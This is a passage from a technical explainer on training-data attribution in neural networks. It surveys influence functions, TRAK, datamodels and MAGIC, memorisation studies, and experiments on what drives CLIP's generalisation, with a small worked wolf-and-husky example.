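| Wolf B | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Husky C | 0 | −0.02 |
| Husky D | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 1.88 | 1.42 |

The contributions add up to the logit, but the retraining effects do not. Husky C contributes nothing, yet removing it and retraining raises the logit slightly, because its presence in the training set changes the other images' contributions.

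The gap between an example's contribution and the effect of removing it can grow with more training. In the version trained to convergence with a penalty on large weights, husky D contributes 0.25 to a logit of 1.17, but removing it and retraining with the same penalty lowers the logit by only 0.12, to 1.05.

Removing an example is also only one way to change the training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing an example, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing one mixture of data with another. An estimate of one of these effects doesn't automatically apply to the others. For example, an estimate of the effect of removing D doesn't necessarily show what would have happened with a different husky in its place.

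### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining once for every training image is far too expensive for a large collection, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the result.

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. They ask how the best weights would shift if one training image counted slightly less, then extend that shift in a straight line to full removal:

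change in f when image i is removed ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹∇Lᵢ

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of image i's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For husky D in the converged example, ∇Lᵢ is (−0.25, 0) and H⁻¹∇Lᵢ is (−0.12, 0.02). The formula predicts a fall of 0.10, much closer to the true fall of 0.12 than D's contribution of 0.25.

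That example suits the method because its loss has a single minimum and training reached it. Neither is usually true of deep networks. H would also have a row and a column for every weight in the network, so programs must approximate it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) found that influence functions were poor at predicting the results of retraining on standard image and text tasks.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the course of training instead of relying on its end point. It adds up, over saved copies of the network, the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients:

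TracIn(x, i) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(x; wₜ) · ∇L(xᵢ; wₜ)

This is close to a training image's term in the path-kernel sum, with the new image's loss in place of its logit. It therefore shares that sum's limitation, since it records what an image added and ignores how later steps would have made up for its absence. SGD-influence, a 2019 method by Hara and colleagues, includes the later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give its estimate for leaving image i out of step s:

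change in loss ≈ ηₛ ∇L(x; w_T) · [Π (I − ηₜHₜ)] ∇L(xᵢ; wₛ)

The product runs over all steps after s, up to the final weights w_T, and I is the identity matrix. Each factor shows how one later step shrinks or redirects the original disturbance.

Datamodels take the opposite approach and learn the effects from a very large number of retrained networks. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image they recorded the margin, which is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit. They then fitted a simple prediction:

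g(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the images i in S

The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the θs, which pushes most of them to zero. The remaining θs estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the margin. The fit's predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on them. This is surprising because the fit treats the whole of training as simple addition.

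Ilyas and colleagues also tested the sets of images that an explanation would name. They removed between 10 and 1,280 images that various methods had ranked as most important for a test image, retrained the network, and compared the changes in margin with those the datamodels predicted. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on satellite photographs. This is strong evidence that datamodel scores describe causes, at least for networks of this size.

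TRAK tries to get similar results from far fewer networks. It treats the trained network as linear in its weights, so that each image is represented by its gradient, and multiplies the gradients by a random matrix to shorten them from millions of numbers to a manageable list φ. The problem is then an ordinary logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a good estimate of the effect of removing one example:

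TRAK(x, i) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Φ is the matrix of shortened gradients for all the training images, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to image i's correct label. The program averages the two parts of this formula over several networks trained on random subsets, multiplies the averages, and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues report that TRAK matched datamodels with about a hundredth of the computation.

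Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the effect of slightly reweighting a training image exactly. They give every image a weight v, where 1 is normal and 0 means removed, and treat the finished network's output as a function of all these weights. A program works backwards from the final output through every training step and finds the slope βᵢ = ∂f/∂vᵢ for each image. The prediction for removing a set S is then

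change in f ≈ −Σ βᵢ, summed over the images i in S

In the two-step example, husky D's slope is 0.47 − 0.15 = 0.32. The 0.15 is how much a stronger pull from D in the first step weakens all the pulls in the second. The predicted falls are 0.45 for wolf A, 0.54 for wolf B, −0.01 for husky C and 0.32 for husky D. The true falls, in the same order, are 0.47, 0.64, −0.02 and 0.33. They differ because the slope is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and removing an example reduces its weight to zero.

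MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights v produce only small changes in these slopes. Many standard training procedures are not smooth without modification. One workaround is to treat the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method can't account for any effect the images had on training before that.

### Scores and costs

The usual measure of these estimates is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To calculate it for one test image, researchers

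1. draw many random subsets of the training set
2. train a network on each subset and record its output for the test image
3. predict each output by adding up the scores of the training images in the subset
4. calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

They then average over many test images. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half of the training set, and trained five networks on each.

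Ilyas and Engstrom instead removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and kept every random choice in training fixed. MAGIC scored 0.96, while the older methods, TRAK and an approximate influence function called EK-FAC, scored about 0.25 at best. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which averages over several networks to predict what a typical one would do, because the test used a single network.

More recent results are a little lower for images. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, averaged over ten networks and also tested a cheaper method, SPELL, which makes each backward pass serve a combination of test images:

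| Method, for 500 test cases | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Small language model, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The language model's score covers only the last stage of training, on 2,048 examples, so it does not show that anyone can trace a language model's outputs to its whole training set. On images, using a fifth of the backward passes halves the score.

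For one CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC takes about as much computation as training three to five networks, or 15 minutes on one processor. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long for one image, but hardly any longer for many images than for one. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, MAGIC would take about 2,500 processor-hours, compared with about 1,400 for training the 300,000 networks used for datamodels, at 17 seconds each.

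Another way to reduce computation is to record during training what attribution will need later. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) does this, adding 2.6% to the training time of a language model with a billion weights. Its LDS of about 0.64 was measured on a much smaller model, because retraining the large one hundreds of times would take too much computation. In general, researchers can check attribution estimates properly only on models small enough to retrain.

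A high LDS is also weaker support for an explanation than it may seem, because the test removes random images rather than the particular ones the explanation names. A method could rank random subsets well and still be wrong about the three images at the top of its list, so it is worth testing those directly, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

### When retraining gives different answers

Because the starting weights and the order of the images are usually random, two networks trained on exactly the same images can give different outputs. If f varies from run to run, the expected squared error of any prediction g splits into two parts:

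E[(g − f)²] = (g − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part is the variation between runs, which the training images can't explain because they were the same in every run.

Datamodels and TRAK estimate what networks trained without wolf A would do on average. MAGIC estimates what this particular network would have done if it had trained without wolf A but with the same starting weights and the same order of images. That seems closer to what people mean when they ask why this network gave this label, but the result may not hold for another network trained on the same photographs.

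Sometimes the outputs vary so much between runs that no method does measurably better than the others. This happened when Nautival tested several methods on a language model with 160 million weights that sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

### Optimisers and learning rates

Methods that follow the course of training often assume plain gradient descent, although most modern networks train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Deng and colleagues measured the damage. They removed one example from a single training step, repeated the rest of training exactly, and compared the true effects with the estimates from SGD-influence and from a version they had rewritten for AdamW. These are the rank correlations for a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits:

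| Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Using the right optimiser improves the estimate in every row, but at the highest learning rate even the corrected estimate is almost useless. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear. This approximation is worse for larger steps, and the errors build up over the rest of training, so estimates for examples used early on tend to be the least accurate. On a language model fine-tuned at low learning rates, the correction raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84.

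These numbers are not comparable with MAGIC's, because adding up the effects of 500 removed images, as in a 1% test on CIFAR-10, is a different task from ranking the effects of single images in single steps. Still, anyone who relies on such a ranking should know which optimiser the method assumed.

### Examples that matter only together

Suppose a training set holds two nearly identical photographs of an unusual white wolf, and either one is enough for the network to recognise a third. Removing just one leaves the third photograph's label unchanged, but removing both changes it. All the estimators above predict the effect of removing a set by adding up scores for single images, so if each photograph's score is the effect of retraining without it, they will predict that removing both leaves the label unchanged. Tailor and colleagues point out that ranking by single scores also tends to fill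 the top of the list with near-duplicates, since each gets a similar score regardless of the others.

A milder version appears in the miniature example. If the converged version includes two copies of husky D, removing one lowers the logit by 0.09 and removing both lowers it by 0.20, more than twice as much.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how repeating a fact across training documents affects attribution in language models. They taught a model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so that only their own documents could be the source. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were right. On the same measures, EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%.

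Yu and colleagues found that much of the failure came from averaging scores over whole documents, when only a few words in each carried the fact. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The improved scores identify documents that teach the fact, but removing any one of the 50 might still not change the answer, because the others can replace it.

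Whole-document scores have also failed when tested directly by removing documents. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the documents most responsible for a language model's toxic output. Training without the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Acting on particular words in the documents worked better.

People can also manipulate attribution scores. Some proposals would use attribution to pay hospitals or companies that jointly train a model, according to how much each one's data helped. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant can considerably inflate its measured contribution while the model's accuracy stays the same. Accuracy checks would not reveal this, so scores used to set payments need separate protection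 against manipulation.

### When one training image makes the difference

In some cases a single training image accounts for much of a network's success on a new one. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such cases in three standard image collections. They define the influence of training image i on test image j as

influence(i, j) = P(correct on j, trained with i) − P(correct on j, trained without i)

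The probabilities are over the randomness in training. If j is i, the result measures memorisation, which is how much the network's success on an image depends on having trained on that image.

Calculating this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the other collections, each network on a random 70% of the training images. Every training image was used to train some of the networks but not others, so Feldman and Zhang could use the same networks for all the comparisons. They then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image with the same label, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

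| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Nearly nine in ten of the affected test images in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the test image and the training image looked very similar. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

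The researchers then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained on the rest. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 percentage points, and the 888 images accounted for 2.38 of those points. The removed images had helped the network classify those 888 images and had done very little for the others.

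"Because it is like this one" is therefore a good causal explanation when an unusual photograph has a near-duplicate in the training set, but only a partial one for most of the other pairs. An influence of 0.15 could mean that networks get the test image right 75% of the time when trained with the training image and 60% when trained without it, so something else must account for most of their success.

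Feldman and Zhang attribute memorisation to the many rare kinds of image in real collections. If a training set has one photograph of a wolf in an odd pose, a network that doesn't learn from it will probably mislabel the next wolf in that pose. But during training, such a photograph can look just like a labelling mistake, so a network that memorises useful exceptions will memorise mistakes too. The 32% of ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of 0.3 or more included both useful exceptions and mistakes. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

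They also tried a shortcut that matters for explanations based on the last layer. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its embeddings, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. With full retraining, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, but with this method only 38 did. The images that the test was supposed to remove had already shaped the embedding. Representer points have the same limitation, so they can miss most of a rare training image's effect.

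### When thousands of images share the work

For about 91% of CIFAR-100 test images and 97% of ImageNet test images, Feldman and Zhang found no memorised training image with an influence of 0.15 or more.

Ilyas and colleagues estimated how many training images must be removed to change a label. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they used datamodels to find a small set of training images whose removal would make networks mislabel the test image on average, and retraining without the set confirmed this in over 90% of cases. Removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough for a fifth of the test images, and removing 250 or fewer was enough for about half. These numbers are upper limits, since a smaller set might also work.

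For half of the test images, the label depended on at most 0.5% of the training set, which might reasonably worry people who rely on such labels. But if a label depends on 250 images together, each accounts for only 0.4% of the margin on average. If a user were shown the top three, removing those three would almost never change the label. For the other half of the test images, the sets were larger.

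In the extreme case, no single image has a noticeable effect. Suppose the miniature training set had 1,000 copies of each image and a step size of 0.0004 instead of 0.4. The first step would still give the new image a logit of 1.6, but removing one copy of husky D would lower it by only 0.0004. In a real network, the differences between random starts would hide an effect that small.

The training images could together produce the label without any particular one being needed. If an explanation shows three wolves in snow, those images would then be samples, like three voters a pollster quotes to explain an election. They may be well chosen, but the viewer still has to work out what they are samples of.

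## Whether closeness to the training set accounts for correct labels on new images

Removing a few training images rarely changes a label that thousands of others support. A stronger test is to remove every training image that closely resembles the new ones. If correct labels depend only on this resemblance, accuracy should then fall sharply. Researchers have run this test on CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021.

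CLIP learns from captioned images. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To label an image, a program embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a wolf" for each possible label, then picks the label whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding.

CLIP was unusually good at labelling sketches. Most networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, nearly all of them photographs, had labelled sketches poorly. CLIP might have learned something more general about animals and objects, or it might have done better only because its training images came from the web, which is full of sketches, and so included closer matches to the test images.

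### Removing the closest images

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) compared these explanations using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and a test set of about 51,000 sketches of ImageNet's classes. It measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of their embeddings in an existing CLIP model. About 3% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training images.

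CLIP labeled sketches correctly more often when the training set contained a closer match. It correctly labeled 35% of the sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. This is what we would expect if resemblance explained the correct labels, but it is weak evidence, because a clear drawing of a popular subject is both easier to label and more likely to have a close match on the web.

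The researchers therefore changed the training set. They first cut LAION to about 200 million images by removing redundant ones, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet image and removed every web image that was more similar to the sketch than this ImageNet image was. For example, if the best ImageNet match for a sketch of a wolf had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every web image with a similarity above 0.6. They call the list of best-match similarities the similarity gap. After the removal, each sketch's best match in the large collection was exactly as similar as its best match in ImageNet.

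This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the collection. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest labelled 44.8% of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2%. The drop is modest but probably not due to chance, since four other models, retrained after much smaller removals aimed at other tests, all scored between 49.6% and 50.5%.

The researchers judged what a collapse would look like from a known trend: among networks trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on sketches. The retrained CLIP model scored 68.3% on ImageNet's standard test, for which the trend predicts about 14% on sketches. CLIP scored 30 points higher than that, although its closest training images were no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet's were. The 14% is only an estimate from a trend line, and one stronger ImageNet network, with 77.2% on the standard test, reached 27.6% on sketches,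 but CLIP's score was still much higher.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that CLIP labels a sketch by its single closest match. It is weaker evidence against the idea that CLIP sums over many moderately similar images, because it equalised only the similarity of the closest match, not the number of close matches. After the removal, 8.9 million web images were still at least 90% as similar to some sketch as the cut-off allowed, compared with 131,000 images in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect these images to contribute greatly to CLIP's accuracy.

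### Removing every drawing

The web images that remained also included many drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues later tried to remove a whole visual domain instead of the closest matches (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They sorted images into three groups, mainly by whether the picture kept fine textures: natural images (such as photographs), renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) and ambiguous cases.

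They labelled 19,000 random web images and 12,000 test images by hand and used some of the web images to train automatic classifiers. They made the classifiers strict, so that about 98% of the images assigned to a domain belonged there, at the cost of discarding many others. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the tests, then trained CLIP on several collections of 57 million images each:

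| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half and slightly raised accuracy on natural images. On most of the rendition tests, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on random web images. This ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so there is no sign that more natural images would have closed the gap.

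The two results are compatible, although the later study presents its own as a direct challenge to the earlier one. The later study's researchers ran their classifiers on the earlier experiment's most heavily pruned collection and found that at least 6.4% of its images were still renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. The earlier experiment had removed the drawings closest to the test sketches and left most other drawings in place. CLIP can therefore do fairly well on a sketch of a dog without a close match in its training set, but does much worse if the training set has almost no drawings of anything.

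The model still learned something about drawings from photographs, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of labels. In further experiments, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions in training to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

### New combinations of familiar parts

CLIP may combine what it learned from different images, which would explain both results. Photographs of dogs might teach it what dogs look like, and sketches of cats might teach it how sketches depict things. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with their own training sets. They started with captioned photographs of all the classes and added pictures in up to five other styles. They tested each model on sketches of the same group of classes. Only the model in the last row was trained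 on sketches of those classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of things not among the test's labels | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of other classes among the test's labels | 28.1% |
| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches of things not among the test's labels | 36.9% |
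| Photographs, four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

The second row is the cleanest test of the idea, because the sketches showed none of the things the model had to name, yet they raised accuracy by 7.6 points. Sketches and four other styles together closed 70% of the accuracy gap between the first row and the last. However, the other styles included the tested classes, and a clip-art dog may closely resemble a sketched dog, so some of this gain could come from ordinary resemblance.

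Oddly, in the fourth row, adding sketches of some of the test's other classes made the model slightly worse than having no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the classes that had sketches in its training data. They also think that combination could explain why CLIP did so well in the first pruning experiment, but say that other causes remain possible.

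The model almost completely failed to combine one style, the rough doodles in a collection called Quickdraw, with classes it had not seen drawn that way. After training on doodles of some classes, it correctly labelled 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes. With doodles, then, it behaved much more like a model that can recognise only what it has seen in training. Removing the names of styles from the captions moved the doodles' embeddings closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the other classes dropped to 0.7%. The model's inner layers still processed doodles differently from the other styles.

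Results are better for ordinary objects that have not appeared together in training. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for test photographs and captions that combined objects never seen together in a CLIP model's training data. Given a caption, the model found the right photograph among its top ten choices almost as often for new combinations as for familiar ones. Its success depended on how common each object was separately, which they summarised with a geometric mean. If one object appeared in 100 training images and the other in 10,000, the mean is √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000.

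There are two reasons for caution. The researchers counted an object as present only if the caption mentioned it and an automatic tagger found it in the image, so some "new" combinations may have been visible in training images whose captions left out one of the objects. Also, to find a photograph with two objects, the model only has to recognise each of them, not understand how they relate.

CLIP is much weaker at working out which properties belong together. It can detect something red, something blue, a cube and a sphere in a scene, but often confuses a red cube and a blue sphere with a blue cube and a red sphere. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its objects' properties. For objects with new combinations of properties, the predicted embeddings usually revealed the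 separate properties, but the predicted image embeddings identified the whole objects less than 20% of the time. This suggests that CLIP has no simple, reusable rule for combining properties.

This kind of model can avoid the limitation. Uselis and colleagues also trained models from scratch on artificial scenes, most of them represented as lists of properties rather than pictures. With enough variety in training, these models recognised unseen objects almost perfectly. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects used in training rose from 30% to 40%.

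### Why combination can work

A network can handle new combinations easily if its embeddings are sums, with one part for the animal and another for the background. The embedding e of a wolf on grass then follows from three other pictures:

e(wolf, grass) = e(wolf, snow) + e(husky, grass) − e(husky, snow)

The logits are weighted sums of the embedding, so a given background adds the same amount to the difference between the "wolf" and "husky" logits whichever animal is in the picture. A network that gives the background no weight in this difference can label a wolf on grass correctly without having trained on one. Overall similarity to the training images would not determine that label, because a picture of a wolf on grass has the same animal as pictures of wolves in snow and the same background as pictures of huskies on grass.

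*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) proved that when embeddings have this additive form and the parts are sufficiently independent, training on two combinations for each value of a property is enough to classify every other combination. In the paper's experiments, networks trained from scratch developed such embeddings only when the training set covered many different combinations. When it covered few, using four times as many images helped little. When it covered more than three-quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the datasets.

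Large collections of web images cover combinations sparsely. LAION-400M, for example, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple". Existing models also have the additive structure only in part. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured it in three families of models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Sums of separate parts explained about 40% to 60% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with more of this structure were better at new combinations. This is only a correlation, but they also prove that, under strict assumptions about training, a model that reliably handles every new combination must have additive embeddings.

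### Choosing a yardstick

All of these tests depend on someone deciding which pictures count as new. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to make pictures that would be new even to models trained on the web. They distorted ImageNet photographs in six artificial ways, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. They had 58 models and 19 people label the pictures, choosing from 16 labels. The best models clearly beat the best person on three of the distortions and did about as well on the other three.

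If the distortions are unlike anything in training, this is good evidence that models can do more than match familiar pictures. But familiarity still helps a lot. Further training on pictures with the same distortions raised one large model's accuracy on photographs covered with stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%.

It is also hard to establish how new the distortions are. Li and colleagues offered three kinds of evidence. They easily found web images with the blur and noise of an older test, models did worse on the new test than on the older one, and the new test was further from LAION in CLIP features. The second is hard to interpret, since a test can be easy either because it resembles the training data or because the models generalise well. The third depends on how CLIP measures similarity.

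The pruning experiment has the same problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked their similarity scores against those of a second, larger CLIP model. Across the six tests, the correlations between the two sets of best-match scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. But two CLIP models may well overlook the same things, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that they removed every highly similar image. A measure based on outlines, for example, might have picked a different 8 million images, just as weighting the features in the miniature example broke the tie between wolves A and B. The removal of whole domains started from human labels but also used classifiers built on CLIP, and someone had to decide what to do with a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug.

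CLIP's embedding is an especially risky measure of similarity for testing CLIP itself. A model that already recognises a sketch as a wolf will tend to place it near other pictures of wolves, so the sketch gets both a close match and a correct label. This effect may account for some of the rise from 35% to 69%.

A removal experiment could not test the claim if we used the path kernel instead, because the weighted sum exists whether the retrained model's accuracy is 44.8% or 14%. Such an experiment can provide evidence against the resemblance explanation only if the experimenters choose the similarity measure before retraining, and only for that measure.

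## Finding in what respect the network treats two images as alike

A similarity score shows how alike a network treats two images, but not which shared property is responsible. In the miniature example, arithmetic can supply the missing part. The logit of 1.6 for the new image at (1, 1) splits by property into 1.2 for snow and 0.4 for the muzzle. It also splits by training image into 0.6 for each wolf, 0 for husky C and 0.4 for husky D. Splitting it both ways at once gives eight parts. The part that training image i adds through property j is

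0.2 × yᵢ × xᵢⱼ × xⱼ

where yᵢ is the training image's label, xᵢⱼ is its number for the property and xⱼ is the new image's number. The 0.2 is the step size of 0.4 times the starting error of one half.

| Training image | Through snow | Through muzzle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wolf B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Husky C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Husky D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

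The totals show only that the two wolves mattered equally and that husky C didn't matter. The middle columns show that snow supplied three quarters of the score, that wolf A contributed mainly through snow and wolf B mainly through the muzzle, and that husky C's two effects cancel.

We can't learn any of this from the totals. Suppose we swap the two properties in every training image, so that wolf A becomes (1, 2), wolf B (2, 1), husky C (1, −1) and husky D (0, −2). The totals for the new image are still 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0.4, but now the muzzle supplies 1.2 and the snow only 0.4. Removing the snow would lower the logit to 0.4 in the original network and to 1.2 in the new one.

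A deep network's tangent kernel is a sum over millions of weights, few of which correspond to anything a person could name. Before anyone can fill in a table with columns such as snow and muzzles, they have to find out which properties the network responds to, and these may not be the ones people would have listed.

### Texture, backgrounds and patterns nobody can see

The best-known example is texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program to repaint pictures of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They asked people and networks to choose among 16 labels for each picture. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's matched the shape. For ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, the figure was 22%, so it relied mostly on texture to judge what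 a picture was like.

Much of this came from the training data. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on ImageNet photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its answers matched the shape 81% of the time.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported 87% for a much larger network, ViT-22B, and Jaini and colleagues reported 99%, as high as the human figure, for an image generator used as a classifier. But the test only sets one property against another, so it can't show that the same things count as shape for the network and for a person, or that both treat anything else in the picture alike.

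A network can also treat two images as alike because of their backgrounds, as the wolves in snow showed. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other classes. In the worst case, with the most misleading background chosen for each object, classifiers got up to 87.5% of the pictures wrong, even when they could label the object correctly without the background. More accurate classifiers relied on backgrounds less.

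The problem persists because it starts in the data. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied networks that recognise individual animals. One of their collections had 13 polar bears from several zoos. Two of the zoos had only females, so a program could learn to tell a bear's sex from its enclosure. When they tested on bears from a zoo that was absent from training, the sexes were still perfectly separable, but only two bears were left to test on.

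A person can at least see a texture or an enclosure. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that networks also use patterns that people can't see. They start from a definition. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, and with labels y of +1 and −1, it is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

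It is robustly useful if that remains true when an opponent may make a small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Many features could pass the first condition and fail the second. In a linear classifier, small changes to many inputs add up. If it has 3,072 inputs, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and weights of about 0.1 in size, then moving every input by 1/255 in the right direction changes the logit by 3,072 × 0.1 × 1/255, or about 1.2. A step of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, and nobody would notice it.

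In the main experiment, the researchers took each training picture in CIFAR-10, picked one of the ten labels at random, and changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network gave that label. They then replaced the picture's original label with the new one. To a person, the labels looked random, and an obvious dog might be marked "ship". The researchers trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with their ordinary labels.

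| Training pictures, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Slightly changed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% |
| Slightly changed pictures, always the next label on the list | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. In the last row, the visible object consistently pointed to the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would have failed almost every time. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about the labels. Some of these small changes, though, are quirks of one network. Nakkiran showed later in 2019 that changes can be constructed that fool a network but are no use for training a new one.

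Newer networks still respond to such changes. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported the best result to date on a standard CIFAR-10 test. Their network, trained to resist small changes, labelled about 74% of the altered pictures correctly.

This is a problem for explanations by example. To explain the label "dog", a network may retrieve three pictures of dogs that look like an excellent match for the image it labeled, while most of the similarity comes from a pattern that is invisible in all four images. The compressed bird photographs that Hoffmann and colleagues used were a milder case of this problem.

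### Editing one property and running the network again

The most direct way to find which property makes the network treat two images as alike is to guess one and test the guess by editing only that property, as the researchers did with the repainted cats and the pasted backgrounds.

The hard part is guessing which property to test, since nobody edits a picture to test a property they haven't thought of. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes one source of guesses. Researchers recorded the activity of a network's neurons on hundreds of thousands of examples and mapped what the neurons jointly represent. On a map of the difference between frying pans and woks, they found the expected shapes, but also noodles. When they added noodles to the corner of frying-pan pictures, the network mislabeled the pictures 45% of the time.

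So noodles were one of the things that made a picture similar to the woks, although more than half the time they weren't enough. Before crediting the whole 45% to noodles, one would want to know how often an irrelevant patch, such as lawn, has the same effect. Other edits designed from these maps worked up to 93% of the time.

Editing one property at a time can also miss properties that work together. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, measure this with a quantity from game theory. For two parts of a picture, it is

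v(both) − v(left) − v(right) + v(neither)

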